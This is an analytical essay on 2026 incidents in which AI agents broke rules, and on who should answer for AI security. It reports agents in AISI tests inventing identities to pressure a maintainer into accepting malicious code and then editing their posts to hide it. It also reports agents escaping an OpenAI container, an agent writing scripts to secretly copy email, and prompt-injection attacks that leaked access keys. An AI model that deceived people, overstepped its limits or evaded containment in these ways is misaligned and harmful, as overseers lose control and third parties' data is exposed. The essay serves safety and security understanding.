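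The institute tested seven models on two simulated networks and found 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%).

The difference is probably smaller than it looks. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One bad run therefore made others more likely, so the ten are not independent. AISI says most of the 19 actions belong to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. That agent invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

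Some of the prompts contained a mistake that led agents to wrongly conclude that they couldn't solve the task without going outside its scope. But in other runs, agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agents believed the people they contacted were part of the exercise. It stopped all the runs within an hour of declaring an incident and has found no resulting harm.

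According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new models. That is hard to believe of the British case, because AISI sells no models, its report is embarrassing for AISI, and GitHub, where much of the activity took place, confirmed that some of it broke the site's terms.

### A badly worded wish, a bad test or a loss of control

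Schneier read AISI's published prompt and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. He sees the Hugging Face break-in the same way. In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026), he and Raghavan write that a filter for bad instructions wouldn't have helped because the instructions were fine. Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection, and Schneier and Raghavan are fairly optimistic that genie-like behaviour will improve too, especially if companies can compete for the best score.

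Developers at first put more of the blame on the tests. In its July statement, OpenAI stressed that it had switched off its safeguards on purpose and that the models were "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations. It traced all three to an outside partner's test environment, according to a copy of its statement that a reader posted under Schneier and Raghavan's essay. If bad tests are the main cause, fixing them should make such incidents rare, and ordinary users should hardly ever see one.

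Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, expects worse incidents. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build trustworthy AI. Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, calls the recent incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. In July he predicted more autonomous cyberattacks if development continues on its current path (The Indian Express, *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*). He told AFP in September that the destruction of humanity was one extreme possibility, but that shutting down a banking system would also be very serious (The Straits Times, *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*).

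Hinton, Bengio's mentor, ran Google's AI laboratory in Toronto and left the company in 2023 to warn about AI. According to Maclean's, he and Bengio both believe that today's systems will lead to superintelligent ones that could end humanity if nobody restrains them. TIME reported that in 2023 they separately estimated that AI would outperform people at every task within 5 to 20 years. Hinton made his forecast before the Hugging Face break-in and didn't base it on such incidents, though they may support it.

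The agents' written reasoning doesn't fit Schneier's account well. If they had merely lacked the background that tells a person not to rob another company, they wouldn't have written that the attack was probably unauthorised. Such text is an imperfect guide to why a model acts, but it shows that the relevant consideration was available to the agents. Schneier and Raghavan themselves cite research in which agents under pressure used tools they had been told not to use. Explaining the request more fully won't help much with such an agent. OpenAI's finding about training suggests that the faulty specification was partly in the rewards, which users never see.

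The best evidence for the developers is an experiment OpenAI ran afterwards. When it gave models the instructions and surrounding software from the public version of ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by as much as a factor of 100 or more. If one agent in ten had attacked outside systems before, a hundredfold drop would still leave one in a thousand doing so. Few users set tasks as hard as ExploitGym's, but a popular product handles a great many tasks. The gym bookings also suggest that milder versions of the problem already occur in everyday use.

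OpenAI at first blamed the test alone. CyberScoop reports that by late August it had concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) as of security.

Whether anybody lost control depends on the definition. A United Nations scientific panel uses "loss of control" for a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents for more than a week, mostly because it hadn't noticed what they were doing. Once it noticed, it began shutting the runs down, and AISI stopped its own runs within an hour. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, still counts the OpenAI case as a significant loss of control, because the agents took over part of the company's computing infrastructure. The incidents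 support Bengio's claim that agents can get past security barriers without being told to. They provide much less evidence about whether people could stop a more capable system that they were watching.

Counting incidents won't test his forecast very well, because companies were already searching for them by September. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour that month. Anthropic's three cases dated back as far as April and became known only because of Hugging Face. In October an international group of scientists made a more testable prediction, that the incidents would become more damaging unless developers contained their models better (BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026)).

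A more informative test would give each new generation of models the same solvable tasks, with and without explicit limits, and with and without the safeguards that customers get. If stating the limits removes most of the misbehaviour, Schneier is largely right. If only the safeguards remove it, the developers have a good case for testing more carefully. Bengio's view would gain the most support if more capable models broke out more often even with clear limits and safeguards in place.

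Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, objects to Bengio's description of agents as willing to cheat and deceive. She replied that attributing recklessness to software is a category error, and that its behaviour is evidence of how well the developer tested and contained it. The missed warnings at OpenAI support her point about containment. But her argument doesn't settle whether better containment will be enough, and developers still need to know why some agents joined the attack while others in the same test refused.

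### Safety or security

The incident was clearly a security breach for Hugging Face, but for OpenAI it was more like an industrial accident, because nobody had attacked the company and its own systems did the damage.

In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), Qi, Huang and many co-authors, including Edoardo Debenedetti and Arvind Narayanan, explain how safety and security traditionally differ. Safety means preventing a system from harming the world around it, and people who work on it mostly think about accidents. Security means protecting the system from people who want to harm or exploit it.

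Qi and colleagues point out that safety and security engineers also calculate risk differently. Accidents happen at a fairly stable rate, so safety engineers can estimate their frequency from past data, while security engineers plan for the worst case.

The 2026 incidents don't fit this division. They were safety problems because nobody intended harm, but an agent that keeps searching for a way to finish its task will look for the weakest point, as an attacker would. Past accident rates would therefore have been a poor guide to what the agents could find. OpenAI had tested its container, but the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. The developers needed to make the assumptions a security engineer would, even though the agents were supposed to be working for them.

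Qi and colleagues worry that important work gets left out when people use the same word differently, though they don't insist on one set of definitions. Academics might call for "AI safety" rules and assume that these cover attackers, while officials who separate safety from security write rules that cover only accidents. One American research programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded work on adversaries. The British institute had "Safety" in its name when the paper appeared and has since replaced it with "Security".

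People who use the different words often fear different things. When somebody summarised Willison's "lethal trifecta" on a forum where many readers worry about human extinction, one reader objected that it "isn't lethal at all" and found it disturbing that Willison would use the word as though he had never thought about the risks of much more powerful AI. Willison's term describes a combination of features that lets a thief read your email. The commenter considers that a minor harm, useful mainly if it teaches the public how unreliable AI can be, while Willison sees a flaw in products people use today that is worth fixing regardless of any forecast about superintelligence.

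Training agents to resist attacks may also contribute to their breaking rules when nobody is attacking. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times. The agent never ran them. OpenAI isn't certain of the cause but suspects the training it used to make its models resist prompt injection.

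## Who is asked to fix it: developers, users, standards bodies or the law

Suppose Anna works for a small accounting firm. She asks her AI assistant to summarise a document from a new supplier, and an instruction planted in the document makes the assistant email a client's tax file to a stranger. One company trained the model, another built the assistant around it, and Anna's firm bought the assistant and connected it to the client folder. The police will probably never find the thief, so the practical argument is about which of the others should have prevented the theft.

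### Faults in the design

Gary McGraw would start with the companies that designed the model and the assistant. His first two books were about the security of the programming language Java. In *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024), he recalls wondering why Java's excellent engineers had made so many security mistakes. He decided that the engineers had had nowhere to learn how to avoid such mistakes, and in 2001 he and John Viega published *Building Secure Software*.

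McGraw studied AI under Douglas Hofstadter at Indiana University in the 1980s. After retiring from the security company Cigital, he returned to AI and co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small research group in Virginia. Its main work on language models is *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024). In this kind of analysis, engineers map a system's parts and the data that passes between them, then ask what could go wrong at each point.

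The analysis lists 81 risks, 23 of which are in what McGraw calls the black box, meaning what only the model's developer controls, such as the choice of training data. He said in Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape Risks* that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta make these risk decisions "on your behalf".

McGraw doesn't think developers can find such faults by penetration testing, which means attacking the finished product. "You cannot pen test your way to security", he told Farrow. When the White House backed a public contest to hack language models at DEF CON, he was angry that officials presented it as a way to secure the models.

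In Anna's case, a tester might discover that the assistant follows instructions written in white text on a white background. The vendor could then strip out hidden text, but the next attacker would put the instruction in ordinary type on page 40. Design reviewers would have asked why a program that reads strangers' documents can also email client files to anyone.

That question is mainly for the company that built the assistant. McGraw's best-known demand is that the model's developer should have to publish what went into the model, like the ingredients on a can of food. Such a label might warn buyers about poisoned training data, but it wouldn't have helped Anna, because the attack arrived in a document after training.

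The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) extends the argument to benchmarks. It compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on buffer overflows and penetration tests. It also cites research from Berkeley showing that a program could get near-perfect scores on eight prominent tests of AI agents without completing any tasks. In *On AI Security*, Schneier (2026) called the Berryville paper a "good report".

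The institute proposes assessing how a company works instead, as the software industry already does with a standard called the Building Security In Maturity Model. For example, an assessor can check whether the assistant's maker reviews its designs. But a company can follow every recommended practice and still sell an insecure product, and the institute concedes that its approach won't produce a security meter either.

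Testing has also found flaws that careful thinking missed. Willison studied the rules for Claude's web access and judged them safe, but Ayush Paul later got past them by experimenting. McGraw's argument is a much stronger case against treating a passed test as proof of security than it is for doing less testing.

### What a user can change

Willison ended his 2025 essay on the lethal trifecta by warning that "the LLM vendors are not going to save us". He notes that vendors had promptly fixed almost all the data leaks that researchers had reported in their own products. But a vendor can't fix a combination of tools that it didn't put together. If Anna's firm had connected one company's document reader to another company's email tool, neither company would have built the system that leaked the file.

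McGraw seems to disagree, since he told TechTarget in *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models* that users have little ability to manage the risks. But the two men are mostly talking about different risks. Anna's firm can disconnect the email tool even though it can't inspect or change the model's training.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of the model, which gives another reason to look beyond the developer. The model may have no information about whether an address belongs to a client's bank or a stranger, but the firm has a list of its clients and their banks. The firm could use a rule like CaMeL's to hold any email that would send a client file to a new recipient until somebody approves that recipient.

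This argument shows where the useful knowledge is, but it doesn't establish who should do the work. A firm with six accountants may have nobody who knows how to write such a rule. The assistant's maker could build it once for all its customers and let each firm supply its own list.

Larger companies struggle too. Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security said that "most organizations are deploying agents faster than they can govern them", according to Poireault. Fogel added that controls designed for human staff can fail with agents. In some attacks, a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included every command the hijacked agent needed.

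### Ten risks, ranked mostly by vote

Anna's firm could at least ask better questions before buying. Steve Wilson started the best-known list of such questions, the Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, in 2023. The list belongs to OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit known for a similar list of risks to websites. Wilson worked on Java at Sun Microsystems and later held senior posts at Citrix and Oracle, according to Techstrong's author page *Steve Wilson*. He is now chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company.

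Wilson recognises that a list works less well for language models than for websites. In an interview that Malware News reposted in 2024, he said a website either is or isn't vulnerable to SQL injection. Every language model takes in untrusted text, so a buyer has to ask how vulnerable it is and in what ways.

OWASP said that contributors chose the entries for its 2025 list through brainstorming, voting and comments from practitioners. For the 2026 edition, they added evidence from 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Cyber Security News reports that the vote counted for about 75% of the ranking and the incidents for about 25%.

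With those weights, a strong vote can outweigh the incident data. Suppose a risk earns 10 points for ranking first, down to 1 for ranking tenth, in both the vote and the incident data. A risk ranked first by voters and tenth in the data would score 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.75, while one ranked fifth by voters and first in the data would score 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 7.

Something like this may have happened to prompt injection, which stayed in first place. The headline of Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) says the top risk "almost didn't make it". But the incidents did change some positions. They moved misinformation up from ninth to seventh, although voters ranked it lower, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*.

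Wilson said in a statement from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) that the incidents had tested the community's expertise. The incidents are a useful check, but they come from public databases of software flaws and AI harms, which miss thefts that were never noticed or never announced.

The top three entries in 2026 are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. All three apply to Anna's case. The document took control of the assistant, the client's data leaked, and the assistant had more power than it needed to write a summary. A buyer who asked the vendor about each entry might have discovered the problem. But the buyer can't tell from the ranking how likely a leak is, and a vendor who has an answer for all ten entries may still sell an unsafe assistant.

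### NIST's catalogue of attacks

The 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, sorts attacks without ranking them. Its six authors came from government, industry and universities. Apostol Vassilev works at NIST and Alina Oprea at Northeastern University. Hyrum Anderson and Alie Fordyce were at Cisco, Maia Hamin at the US AI Safety Institute and Xander Davies at its British counterpart. They reviewed the research literature, consulted experts and took public comments on a draft.

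The taxonomy gives each attack a code. Anna's firm could report an indirect prompt injection as NISTAML.015, and a researcher elsewhere would know what kind of attack it meant. The taxonomy lists that attack under three kinds of damage, because planted text can also stop a system from working or make it give false answers. Shared codes make it easier to compare incidents across companies that would otherwise invent their own terms.

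Vassilev and colleagues say their terms are a starting point and don't cover everything. They don't recommend how much risk a company should accept, since that depends on its circumstances. They also say the document is voluntary, sets no legal standard and provides no defence under any law. The assistant's maker therefore couldn't escape responsibility for Anna's leak just by citing the taxonomy.

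A year before the 2025 edition appeared, McGraw told Farrow that NIST was "piling up the attacks" and believed that a system which survived all the known ones could be called secure. The 2025 edition doesn't make that claim, and it has a section on the theoretical limits of defences. But a company could easily misuse the catalogue by calling its system secure because it survived the listed attacks.

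### What vendors do with bug reports

Lists based on incidents also depend on companies publishing flaws in their products. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, planted instructions that made agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub reveal access keys. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that all three paid him. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid $100. GitHub first dismissed his report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500. The amount Google paid is not public.

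None of the companies published a security advisory or assigned a CVE number, although Anthropic added a warning to its documentation. Security teams scan their systems for flaws that have CVE numbers, so their scans would not have flagged old versions still in use. Researchers who count CVEs would also have missed all three flaws.

The companies have a partial excuse. A CVE normally lists the version customers can install to remove a flaw, but a vendor may only be able to make a prompt injection less likely to work. Customers could still respond to a warning by disconnecting the agent or replacing their keys.

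In November 2025, Google's rules for its coding tool, Antigravity, listed data theft and running an attacker's code through prompt injection as "known issues". Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, notes that reports of them therefore earned no reward, though Google said it was working on fixes. According to a post in AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025), one researcher whose report Google rejected on these grounds published the details.

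"Data theft through prompt injection" covers many different flaws, and a researcher who finds a new one has less reason to tell Google privately if Google won't pay for it, though it makes sense not to pay for repeat reports of the same flaw. Google did pay Pillar Security for an Antigravity flaw that bypassed the tool's Secure Mode. CyberScoop reports that Pillar told Google about it on 6 January 2026 and that Google fixed it on 28 February.

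Microsoft normally pays nothing for a prompt injection in Copilot that affects only the person who typed it. That rule wouldn't exclude Anna's case, because the victim was someone else. But Microsoft may also reject reports about a type of flaw if it is already investigating a broad fix, and prompt injection could easily be one such type.

Companies also now have far more reports to read. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* says that Microsoft paid 562 researchers a record total of more than $20 million in its latest bounty year. Apple limited how many open reports each researcher could have. According to Sims, in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, the limit at first blocked five reports from the security firm Bynario, including one about a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Bynario had found more than 50 flaws in three weeks with ChatGPT, compared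 with the eight it reported to Apple the year before.

### Making somebody pay

Schneier has long argued that companies will neglect security as long as other people are harmed by their mistakes and they are not. In his book *Click Here to Kill Everybody* (2018), he called for regulation and for making software companies liable for insecure products. In his essay *AI and Trust* (2023), he applies the argument to AI and calls on governments to regulate the people and companies that build and control AI systems, because punishing a program achieves nothing.

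Suppose the assistant has a million customers, and each year one in a thousand suffers a leak that costs $10,000. Together, the customers lose $10 million a year. A fix would cost the vendor $2 million, but the leaks cost it only $500,000 in lost sales, so it makes more money by leaving the flaw in place. If the vendor had to compensate its customers, fixing the flaw would save it $8 million a year.

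Real cases are harder, because a court would have to divide the blame between the model's developer, the assistant's maker and Anna's firm. It would also need a standard of reasonable care. That standard would be hard to set if, as McGraw warns, nobody can measure AI security, although a court could ask whether the vendor had reviewed its design or ignored earlier reports. Strict liability, which applies even to a careful company, would remove the need for such a standard but could drive small firms and volunteer programmers out of the market.

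The European Union has moved partway towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted personal data, but not a breach of privacy alone. Anna's client couldn't claim under it if all that had happened was that a stranger had read the file.

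The client could more easily claim against Anna's firm under European data-protection law, which also requires the firm to report a leak that could harm the client, normally within 72 hours. The clearest legal duties therefore fall on a small business that can't change the model or the assistant. Schneier and McGraw want the companies that can change them to carry more of the burden.

Newer reporting rules do apply to makers. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software in Europe to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours, and to inform affected users. Guan's demonstrations wouldn't have triggered this duty, because no criminal was involved. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, which it defines mainly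 by deaths, injuries and the risk of catastrophe, so a stolen tax file wouldn't count.

McGraw wants regulators to look inside the model before anything goes wrong. In a 2024 keynote, he described the 23 black-box risks as "screaming out for regulation", and his institute's analysis suggests a way for regulators to manage each one. Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a training-data summary, which resembles his ingredients label.

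### Whittaker's objection to access

Meredith Whittaker questions whether companies should build assistants with so much access at all. She is president of the Signal Foundation, the non-profit behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. She used to work at Google, where she helped organise the 2018 staff walkout over sexual harassment. She also co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

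At the South by Southwest festival in March 2025, Whittaker described an agent that finds a concert, buys tickets and tells your friends. It would need access to your browser, payment card, calendar and messages, and would probably send much of this data to a company's servers for processing. Encryption protects a message between two phones, but an agent that can read the screen has access to the message after the phone decrypts it, so an attacker who hijacks the agent can read the message without breaking the encryption.

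Her objection concerns third parties, whom the argument about vendors and users tends to leave out. Anna's firm chose the assistant, but the client whose file leaked never agreed to let an AI agent read it. Warning users about risky combinations of tools doesn't protect the people who write to those users.

Two months later Signal acted on this concern. Microsoft's Recall feature for Windows regularly saves pictures of the screen so that an AI system can search them. Signal began blocking such pictures of its Windows app by default, using a function that film companies rely on to prevent copying. It warned that the block could interfere with screen readers, which blind people use, and let users switch it off. Whittaker wants operating-system makers to give apps a proper way to refuse access, so that developers don't need such workarounds.

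That would protect messages inside Signal, but it wouldn't have protected the tax file once Anna had saved it in the firm's client folder. The firm would also have to keep the assistant out of that folder, and then the assistant couldn't help with most of an accountant's work. Whittaker accepts this loss of convenience, but a company that sells assistants has a reason not to, and a firm that has already paid for one may too.
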